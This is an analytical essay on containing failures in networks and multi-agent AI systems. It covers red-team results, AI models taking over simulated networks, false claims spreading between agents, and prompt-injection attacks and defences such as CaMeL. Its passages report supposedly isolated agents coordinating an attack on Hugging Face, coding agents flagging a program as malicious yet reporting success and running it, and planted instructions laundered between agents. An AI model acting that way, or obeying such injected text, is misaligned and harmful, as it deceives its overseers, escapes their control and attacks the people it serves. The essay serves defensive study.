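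Some impressive figures for segmentation count the routes open to an intruder, and they are weak evidence about the outcomes of attacks. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) used real network traffic to study micro-segmentation, which draws boundaries around individual applications or machines. It reports that micro-segmentation left an intruder 99% fewer ways to exploit the network's vulnerabilities, though the vulnerabilities remained. But an intruder needs only one route, and a network that had 10,000 would still have 100 after a 99% cut. The risk depends on how hard those are to find and use.

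Building the zones is also difficult. In *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues note that experts widely recommend segmentation but give no clear guidance on which design is best. Another Lincoln Laboratory report, *A Model of Network Porosity* by Riordan, Lippmann and colleagues (2016), calls the process "more of an art than a science" and warns that later changes to a network can violate the assumptions behind its original design. According to *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026), practitioners consistently report that these projects often miss their aims or end before completion. Its survey covered people with direct experience of failed projects, so it does not show how common failure is.

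### Red teams in real networks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) is one source of published tests on working networks. In 2022 one of its red teams tested a large critical infrastructure organisation with several geographically separate sites and what the agency called a "mature cyber posture". Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening* reports that the team used deceptive emails to get access to two workstations, moved from there to a misconfigured server, and then gained full control of every workstation connected to the organisation's device-management server. In the graph, this route is an arrow into shared administration, and the physical distance between the sites did not block it.

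The team then came close to several sensitive business systems. CISA reports that a request for a second form of identification stopped it at one. The team had a workable plan for another but ran out of time, and an intruder without a deadline might have carried that plan out. The organisation detected none of the movement between machines. The team also deliberately took conspicuous actions to see whether anyone would react, and most drew no response. This organisation was close to the top row of the table in the four-boundary calculation.

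A 2023 assessment of a US federal civilian agency found similar weaknesses in detection (CISA, 2024). The agency did not collect and analyse its logs effectively, and CISA says bureaucratic processes and decentralised teams hindered its defenders. So modularity in an organisation can make containment harder. For example, if one team manages the firewall and another manages the logs, an intruder may cross a boundary without either team having enough information to notice.

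The third assessment concerned another critical infrastructure organisation. According to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the team got in through a remote-access program left behind by a third party's earlier security test. It then compromised a *domain controller*, a server that holds the accounts and permissions for a Windows network. According to CISA (2024), the team also compromised an operator's dashboard for industrial equipment.

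In these tests, experienced attackers moved between parts of large organisations mostly through administrative and leftover access, which the simulations above largely leave out. The results can't be used to estimate how often intruders succeed, because they cover only three organisations, both of the critical infrastructure organisations had asked for the test, and CISA published the results because they contained lessons. They also don't show how the same networks would have fared with different zones.

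### NotPetya at Maersk

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It entered through a compromised software update, a trusted channel. Columbia SIPA (2022) identifies the two tools it combined as EternalBlue, a Windows exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency, and Mimikatz, which a French researcher had created in 2011. EternalBlue exploited a software flaw and Mimikatz collected stored credentials, so NotPetya could also infect a machine without the flaw if its password was stored on an infected machine nearby in the network.

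The Danish shipping company Maersk was among NotPetya's victims. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPetya Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, the company's security chief says the attack destroyed 49,000 laptops and knocked all printing and file-sharing offline. Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, a newsletter article, gives about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, so the 49,000 may include both. The article puts Maersk's losses at $250 million to $300 million.

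Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each synchronised its data with the others so that any one could replace the rest. Bekker (2018), citing an account in *WIRED*, explains that this plan had not allowed for the loss of all of them at once. The copies gave excellent protection against independent hardware failures but almost none against a program that could spread to every copy.

One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server off the network before the attack. Bekker places the server in Ghana, while Maersk's security chief said it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk used the data on it to rebuild its network. Being disconnected for a few hours protected this copy better than any of the planned backups. Maersk could have had the same protection deliberately by keeping a recent copy offline.

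### Attackers that do not get tired

Human intruders are limited by hourly pay, boredom and the need for sleep. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how a language model performs at the same work. Its test network, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploration to full takeover, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, which requires moving through many machines. The model could process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and software condensed its earlier work so it could continue.

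In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Progress continued as the token budget grew, up to the limit, so an attacker could get further by paying for more tokens. By May, Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

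This network had no defensive software, no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so $q$ in the earlier calculation was zero.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted route. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against misuse switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

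Zero Energy had three separate account directories, for corporate work, management and research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research part. A misconfigured router weakens the result as evidence against segmentation, because it let the models contact protected internal services directly, without first taking over the machines at the edge of the network. The models had no login credentials, but they started behind a boundary that they should have had to cross. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test the models from both outside and inside.

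A faster intruder is more likely to get through even if the chance of success per try stays the same. Suppose defenders of the same four boundaries always remove an intruder eight hours after the attack begins. An intruder who makes one try an hour gets eight tries and has about a 0.5% chance of the four successes needed. One who tries every ten minutes gets 48 tries and has about a 72% chance. A response time that was adequate against people may therefore be far too slow against a program. At $168 a run, an attacker can also afford several runs at once.

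AI agents have also crossed boundaries outside tests of this kind. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them jointly attacked the company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the evaluation group METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that detection still works against such attackers. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 52% success rate in evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. If that pattern holds, newer models cross boundaries more easily but are still often detectable, which favours defenders who monitor their networks.

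*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. An AI attacker took over an undefended company network of about 20 machines in seven segments, using credentials it found along the way. Reused passwords let it move between segments that were meant to be separate. Alias Robotics' press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that active AI defence reduced the attacker's success from 100% to 0% in several configurations. Alias Robotics sells such defences, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but the direction of the effect agrees with the calculation.

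The UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similarly limited conclusion from Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, who said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to detect intruders quickly and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. A ground station's operators would therefore need to decide in advance which links a program may cut without human approval. Disconnecting the maintenance server for an hour does little harm, but cutting the link to a drone in flight on a false alarm could lose the drone. An intruder who learns what triggers the cut can also cause it deliberately.

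## Errors that spread through messages between AI agents

Suppose four language-model agents prepare a flight for a surveillance drone. One summarises reports about the area, another plans the route, a third estimates the battery use, and a fourth reviews and approves the plan. If the summarising agent crashes, the planner's software can detect that its message is missing and restart the agent. But if the agent reports that a 140-metre radio mast on the route is 40 metres high, the message arrives on time and in the right format, so even a strict interface accepts it.

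The planner then sets an altitude of 90 metres, and the battery agent bases its estimate on that altitude. The reviewer confirms that 90 metres clears a 40-metre mast and approves the plan. The documents are consistent because they all rely on the same wrong mast height. The drone hits the mast even though every partition and firewall has worked. An attacker could cause the same accident by planting the wrong height in a report, without using hidden instructions to hijack any agent.

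In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors spread, following one false claim at a time. They counted a claim as adopted if an agent's output stated it or depended on it. The 90-metre altitude counts as adoption even if the route never mentions the mast, because correcting the mast's height would require the planner to change the altitude, but a search for the claim's wording would miss it.

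### When a false claim multiplies

Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$ of the conversation. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output, and 0 otherwise. The adoption probability $\beta$ is the chance that one agent's output leads an agent that reads it to adopt the claim in the next round. The correction rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, through checking, correction or forgetting.

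An agent stays free of the claim only if none of the outputs it reads passes the claim on. If these chances are independent, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j \bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers new adoptions. While the claim is still rare, every $s_i$ is small, so $1-s_i$ is close to 1 and the square bracket is close to $\beta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j$. Writing $\mathbf{s}$ for the list of probabilities, $A$ for the table of links and $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, gives

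$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

The *spectral radius* of the graph, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly its links multiply whatever circulates in it. To see what it means, give every agent a positive number. In each round, replace an agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The average factor by which the numbers grow per round, over many rounds, is the spectral radius. (Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$.)

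In a four-agent star, a hub reads three workers and each worker reads only the hub. If the hub starts with $\sqrt{3}$ and each worker with 1, then after one round the hub has $1+1+1=3$ and each worker has $\sqrt{3}$. Every number has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, so the spectral radius is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. In a fully connected group of four, each agent reads the other three. If they all start with 1, they all have 3 after one round, so the spectral radius is 3.

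At this early stage, each round multiplies the claim's presence by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$. The claim grows if that factor exceeds 1, which means

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Larger and denser groups pass this threshold at lower adoption probabilities. The table uses $\delta = 0.08$, which Xie and colleagues fitted to one star-shaped group.

| Group | Spectral radius | Adoption probability above which a claim grows |
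|---|---|---|
| Star of four | 1.73 | 4.6% |
| Star of ten | 3 | 2.7% |
| Fully connected group of four | 3 | 2.7% |
| Fully connected group of ten | 9 | 0.9% |

The fitted adoption probability in that star was 0.42, about nine times the threshold, which gives a growth factor of 1.65 per round. A fully connected group had a lower adoption probability (0.26) and a slightly higher correction rate (0.10), but its extra links offset both, and its growth factor was 1.68.

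The condition makes one-way pipelines look safer than they are. In a chain of four agents, the first reads no other agent's messages, so its number becomes zero after one round. The second agent's number becomes zero a round later, and all four are zero after four rounds. The spectral radius is therefore zero, and the condition predicts no growth at any adoption probability. But a false claim only has to pass down the chain once to ruin the result. Xie and colleagues fitted an adoption probability of 0.985 to one such pipeline, and at that rate a claim survives three handovers about 96% of the time. The spectral radius shows whether a claim can multiply by circulating, so a low value is not evidence that a pipeline stops errors from spreading.

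Xie and colleagues first tested the full equation with groups of five agents over five rounds, counting an agent as infected once it repeated a random codeword. The curves fitted closely, but a codeword is neither true nor false, so this was a test of copying. On records of realistic planted claims, the mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points. The equation also gives every agent the same adoption probability and treats their decisions as independent, which is doubtful for agents built on the same model. The researchers call the growth condition a heuristic and say it is not a calibrated predictor of risk.

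### Planted errors in six frameworks

Developers usually connect agents with ready-made software called a framework. Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, each with three or four agents. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work down a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI connect agents in a star around a supervisor or manager, and in AutoGen and CAMEL every agent reads a shared conversation. They gave the first or central agent a plausible but outdated piece of project information and tracked which agents then used it.

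In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up adopting the error. In the sixth, LangChain, average adoption was 89.2%. In the groups with a shared conversation, the error reached every agent within three steps. The groups included reviewers or quality checkers, but these did not reliably stop the spread. A reviewer at the end of a chain, like the one that approved the 90-metre altitude, sees only what earlier agents have produced, so it may have no independent information to check the error against.

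The researchers put the error in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are designed to follow, so that agent was very likely to accept it. The experiment therefore measures how far an error spreads once accepted, but provides little evidence about how often agents accept errors.

A second set of experiments also tested whether agents accepted false claims planted in ordinary messages. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics and school science, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and attack. Plainly stated false claims seldom reached the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, where they reached it in 46.7% of runs. Disguised claims reached it in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The adoption probability depends heavily on how a claim is presented, so it is not a fixed property of a group of agents.

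Network shape alone doesn't explain CrewAI's lower figures. LangGraph has the same star pattern and number of agents, and therefore the same spectral radius, but disguised claims succeeded in 98% to 100% of its runs. The frameworks differ in how they route messages and reuse earlier results, and a diagram of which agents read whose messages doesn't show these differences.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time because later work builds on them. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The group had accumulated an average of one round of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, 2.9 rounds at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. These figures count the bad work done before the correction, which naturally increases with delay, and don't measure how much of it the group repaired.

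### Links that improve accuracy and links that spread error

Under the growth condition, cutting links until $\beta\rho(A)$ falls below $\delta$ should keep errors from spreading. But agents also use links to compare answers, and a group with too few links loses that benefit. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a group can have enough links for accuracy without having enough to spread errors.

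To calculate accuracy, they assume that each agent has its own answer, receives one from each neighbour and adopts the majority answer. In their example of 32 agents, each answer has a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others. An agent then needs 16 neighbours (17 answers, including its own) to be right at least 90% of the time.

Suppose an agent exposed to a false claim uses it with probability $q$, and an agent using the claim exposes each neighbour to it an average of $\tau$ times before receiving a correction. The example sets $\tau$ at 0.12. If every agent has $k$ neighbours, each agent using the claim causes about $q\tau k$ new adoptions early on, and the claim spreads when $q\tau k$ exceeds 1.

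| Chance of using the claim, $q$ | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Neighbours at which the claim starts to spread | Range that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 50 (more than the group has) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12.5 | none |

No arrangement of links works in the last row. Niu and colleagues proved that this holds for irregular groups too, because the spectral radius is never lower than the smallest number of neighbours any agent has. Halving $q$ from 2/3 to 1/3 creates a workable range without removing any links, so better checking by each agent is an alternative to a sparser network.

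In a group of this size, the risk of a large cascade changes gradually around the threshold, so large cascades can still occasionally occur in a design on the safe side of it. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks and counted a cascade as large if at least seven of the 32 agents used the claim. With $q$ at 1/3, large cascades occurred in 4.6% of simulations with 16 neighbours and 19.6% with 30. With $q$ at 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%.

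All this assumes that each extra link adds exposure. If each agent can instead send only a fixed total amount, divided among its neighbours, then having more neighbours weakens its influence on each, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. A shared conversation is closer to the first case, because the writer can reach another reader with no extra effort. A drone that has limited radio time and must contact each of the others separately is closer to the second.

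The two halves of the calculation also make different assumptions about how agents treat messages. An agent that waited for a majority of 17 answers would ignore a single false one, but in the error model one neighbour can be enough to pass the claim on. The trade-off applies most directly to groups that vote on the answer to a task but accept one another's background facts without a vote. If the agents share a model and tend to make the same mistakes, 17 answers improve accuracy less than 17 independent ones would, so reaching the same accuracy requires more links or may be impossible.

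Niu and colleagues added a small experiment in which six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 model answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. One copy received a false answer and passed it to its neighbours with a stated reliability of 0.80. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the false answer when each copy had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five.

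The increase follows almost entirely from the set-up. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 0.80, and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the false answer regardless of the number of links. On 12 questions, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other copies when each copy had two neighbours and 33% when each had four or five. The set-up allowed no more than 33%, so the levelling-off is not evidence about dense networks in general. Niu and colleagues call the experiment a test of instruction-following. The result still matters in practice, because a model that follows reliability labels perfectly will spread a false claim whenever the label is wrong.

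### Groups compared with a single agent

A designer can avoid false messages between agents by using only one agent, so it matters how much better a group performs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, compares the two. The revised version covers 260 configurations, built from nine models, six sets of tasks and five designs. Every design had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

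One design used a single agent. In the independent design, several agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised design, the agents debated with one another. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct communication between workers.

The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another followed the news, centralised groups raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, independent groups cut success from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object in three turns.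 A centralised group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting between separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Averaged over all tasks and group designs, working in a group changed success by −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These are *trace-level* measures, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the records of the agents' work to gauge how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of final error rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, and multiplying that by either figure would give more than 100%.

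The difference in final failures is much smaller. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of group failures to single-agent failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for independent groups, which failed 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for centralised groups, which failed 53.7%. The trace-level figure alone did not significantly predict success in their statistical model. They think the efficiency and overhead of coordination better explain the differences between designs. Centralised groups took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, which left less of a fixed budget for the task.

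The figure of 17.2 is also odd as evidence of spread, because the independent agents exchanged no messages, so an error in one could not reach another. Errors went straight into the combined answer because the final step joined the agents' answers without comparing them. This design had the lowest average success of the five, even though its agents were completely isolated from one another. If a mission depends on the combined output, some part of the system has to compare the agents' answers as well as keep the agents apart.

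### The hub as filter and as source

Kim and colleagues' results seem to favour a central orchestrator, while the six-framework experiments suggest that errors are most dangerous when they begin at the centre. The findings are compatible because they concern errors that begin in different places.

Xie and colleagues planted the same kind of error at either the hub or a worker in two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. Errors planted at the hub reached 100% adoption in both frameworks, while errors planted at a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A worker's false claim can reach the other workers only through the hub, which may reject it or not repeat it, whereas the hub's own false claim goes directly to the workers.

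The growth model predicts the direction of this difference but greatly underestimates its size. In a star with three workers, it gives an error at the hub only $\sqrt{3}$ times the early weight of an error at a worker, whereas the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. The model assumes that claims pass equally easily in both directions between hub and workers, but the measurements suggest that they pass much less easily from worker to hub. This is the filtering that a designer wants from a hub.

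Kim and colleagues also observed filtering. Their centralised groups left out previously established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and contradicted themselves less often. An orchestrator can catch such errors when it combines the workers' results. The experiment did not start with a false claim in the orchestrator, so it provides no evidence about what happens when the orchestrator is wrong.

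Whether a hub helps therefore depends on where errors are likely to begin. If an error begins at random in one of LangGraph's four agents, the two measured rates imply an average adoption of about 32%. In the fully connected frameworks, a planted error reached every agent. A star is clearly better against accidental mistakes, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can choose the entry point and picks the hub.

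On a web-research task, Kim and colleagues tested groups that mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, centralised groups with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. A team with a limited budget might therefore reasonably put its cheapest model at the centre, but an error accepted there does the most harm. In the flight-planning example, a safer arrangement would keep the orchestrator from reading raw outside reports and have a separate program compare its statements with a map database.

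### Checking claims and sending them back

Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks messages between agents without changing how the agents are linked. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer blocks the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an order to rewrite it. After a limited number of failed rewrites, the layer removes the contradicted claim and sends the rest. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the layer sends it with a warning label or, in the stricter settings, first checks it against outside sources.

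The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compared it with agents that simply reviewed their own output before sending it.

| Method | Runs in which the planted claim did not reach the final output | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 101 s | 13,212 |
| Checking layer, fastest setting | 89% | 150 s | 20,789 |
| Checking layer, middle setting | 93% | 179 s | 30,947 |
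| Checking layer, strictest setting | 94% | 215 s | 56,314 |

In a related test, only about 2% of runs with no defence stayed free of the false claim. When parts of the layer were removed one at a time, it protected 3.1% of runs without the power to block messages, although it still detected false claims. It protected 40% without the step that splits messages into single claims. Detecting an error therefore gave almost no protection unless the layer could also stop the message and have it rewritten.

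Protection was below average in some cases. In LangGraph, the fastest setting protected only 58.3% of runs against one type of disguised claim, and only 20% of runs on data-analysis tasks. More checking did not always improve protection. Against another type of disguised claim, the strictest setting protected 45% of runs on science questions, while the fastest protected 82.5%. Each figure for a single kind of task comes from only 40 runs.

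A system can contain errors by failing to complete its task, as happened with two other defences. One judged whether each message was safe and replaced unsafe messages with a placeholder, and the other restricted which agent could act after which. They kept planted claims out of the final output in 71% to 83% of runs, depending on the task type. But the agents completed their tasks safely in only 5% to 26% of runs, compared with 83% or more with the checking layer.

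When Xie and colleagues fitted their equation to the protected groups, the adoption probability in the LangGraph star was 0.07 with the fastest setting and 0.04 with the strictest, down from 0.42 without protection. By the end of the observed rounds, 18% of agents had adopted the claim with the fastest setting and 4% with the strictest, compared with 80% without protection. But the fitted correction rate was zero in both cases, so $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$. If the fit is right, adoption was still doubling about every six rounds with the fastest setting and every ten with the strictest. A correction rate estimated from such a short run is uncertain, but the results suggest that a layer that works for a short task may not protect a group of agents that runs for days.

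The layer can also reject correct information. If its outside check wrongly confirms that the mast is 40 metres tall, the layer will record that height as a trusted fact. It will then treat a later, correct report of 140 metres as a contradiction and send it back for rewriting. Because every message passes through it, the layer is itself a hub, and an error in its record can reach every agent. A safe design would need to let people or independent sensors overturn confirmed claims, and to list all the later work that depended on those claims. The layer's record of where each claim came from and which other claims relied on it could supply that list.

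### Newer models

Most of these numbers come from models that are no longer the strongest. The most capable models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, a tiny fraction of what the models in AISI's network tests could use. Niu and colleagues used only grok-4.3, and Xie and colleagues do not name the model that ran their agents. The exact adoption rates may not hold for newer systems.

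The best-supported pattern in Kim and colleagues' data is that once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks in a set, adding more agents improved results little or made them worse. On a set of software-repair tasks, single agents averaged 52.2%, and all four group designs did slightly worse. As newer models pass the 45% level on more kinds of task, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for dividing work among agents. Other reasons may remain, such as giving each agent access to only the files and controls it needs.

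Newer models will probably reject more claims that conflict with what they know or with other material they are given. In the six-framework tests, agents already rejected most plainly stated false claims. Better reasoning helps much less when nothing in the conversation contradicts a claim. For example, a mast could plausibly be 40 or 140 metres high, and no agent, however capable, can tell which is right from the report alone.

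The same limit applies to conventional software on a drone. A route planner that uses every position it receives has an adoption probability of 1, whatever model produced the positions. The planner can correct a false position only by comparing it with another source, such as a separate sensor, a stored map or a second drone that sees the same object from another angle.

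## Malicious instructions carried in data between AI modules

The false mast height led the flight-planning agents to a bad plan, but each agent still did the job its operator had assigned. Outside text can also change which job an agent does. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a report about the area to send the mission file to an outside address. The summarising agent's model receives its operator's instructions and the report as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts it should obey. If the model follows the planted instruction, the attack is a *prompt injection*, in which a model treats material it should only read as an instruction.

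The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so the software around it has to provide any dependable separation.

### How dividing the work can widen the damage

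Splitting an AI system into agents with separate permissions does not always contain a planted instruction. Suppose a summarising agent can only read files and a different agent controls the mail account. A hijacked summariser cannot send mail itself, but it reports to an orchestrator, which acts on the report and gives orders to the mail agent. The planted request can pass through these ordinary messages until it reaches an agent with permission to carry it out. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, because a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has none. In a graph of trust relationships, an arrow therefore leads from the summariser to the mail account, even though the summariser doesn't have the password.

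In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured how often agents in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT act on malicious instructions planted in data, using four models from OpenAI and Google. A user asked the agents to look at a web page, and the page led them to a program that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. The planted text was written to look like a status report, the kind of message that agents use to decide what to do next. The agents ran the program in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Conventional prompt injections, which target a single agent, worked in at most 1% of trials.

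The reported averages for AutoGen may be too low. The paper's AutoGen results for individual models average 67% to 77% for web pages and 58% to 64% for local files, so the two sets of averages seem to have been swapped.

Refusals by individual agents gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran a malicious program when the user directly asked it to, but groups of agents built on GPT-4o did so in 58% to 90% of the web-page trials. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program.

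Those models are now old, but later tests also found weaknesses. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a six-agent system in which malicious instructions in outside material, such as replies from web services, succeeded in 43% of attempts. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31%, and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator's choices succeeded in 28%. The last kind did the most damage per success, because controlling one agent gave the attacker control of the whole group.

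*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex, first with the main agent working alone and then with it forced to delegate to a subagent, with nothing else changed. Both products resisted explicit planted instructions in every test, but other kinds of poisoned content got through. With one kind, Claude Code failed in 31 of 180 runs when its main model, Opus 5, worked alone, and in 128 of 180 when it delegated to the smaller Haiku 4.5. Codex failed in 172 of 180 runs alone on the same kind of content, which left little room for delegation to make it worse. Delegation did harm when the subagent was easier to fool than the main agent. That arrangement may be common, since cheaper models are an obvious choice for subagents, but because the experiment forced the delegation, it does not show how often the products would fail in normal use.

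A model that resists explicit malicious instructions may still follow them if an attacker keeps adjusting them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that share notes while searching for prompt injections, and reports that the injections they find still work on frontier models.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Designers can instead place the boundaries between modules so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern limits what the agent can do.

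The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. For example, a customer-service agent might only be able to send a link to the last order or point to the password settings. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar once and send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the text of the email.

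Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that may return only a narrow answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice but can do nothing else. Context minimisation deals with malicious users by deleting a customer's request once the model has turned it into a database query, so the request's wording cannot make the model offer a discount when it writes the reply.

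The remaining two patterns allow more complicated work. In the *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers only by name, for example "the address found in the file", and conventional software fills in the real address when a tool needs it. The *code-then-execute* pattern extends this by having the planning model write a complete program for the task.

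### One request, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the last two patterns and adds a record of where every value came from. Suppose a flight supervisor asks an assistant to read the area report and send her a summary. The planning model sees her request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the report. It writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

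```
report  = read_file("area_report")
summary = reader("Summarise in five sentences", report)
send_email(to="supervisor", body=summary)
```

A conventional program called an interpreter runs these lines in order. After the first line, it stores the report with labels for its source and permitted readers. On the second, it passes the report to the quarantined model, which can only return text, and the summary inherits the report's labels. Before the third, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the tool call. A sensible policy here would require that the recipient came from the supervisor's own request and is allowed to read the contents. Both conditions hold, so the interpreter sends the email.

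If the report contains the planted request for the mission file, the quarantined model may well follow it. But the program has no line that opens that file, and the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the report.

The labels are needed when the plan has to use a value from outside. If the supervisor asks the assistant to send the summary to the report's author, the program must take the address from the report, where an attacker may have planted a different one. The program would then run as planned but send the summary to the attacker. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that separating the two models protects the choice of actions, while the labels protect the data those actions use. Here the policy can reject an address that came from outside, or require the supervisor to confirm it.

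### Passing work between protected agents

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a group that is unsafe even though every agent in it runs CaMeL. An orchestrator gets details of job applicants from a database agent, summarises them, and has a notification agent send the summary to a colleague. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

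The planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator never receive that instruction. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore processes the planted instruction as trusted text and adds a second message that sends the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because the text is no longer treated as untrusted once it passes from one agent to another.

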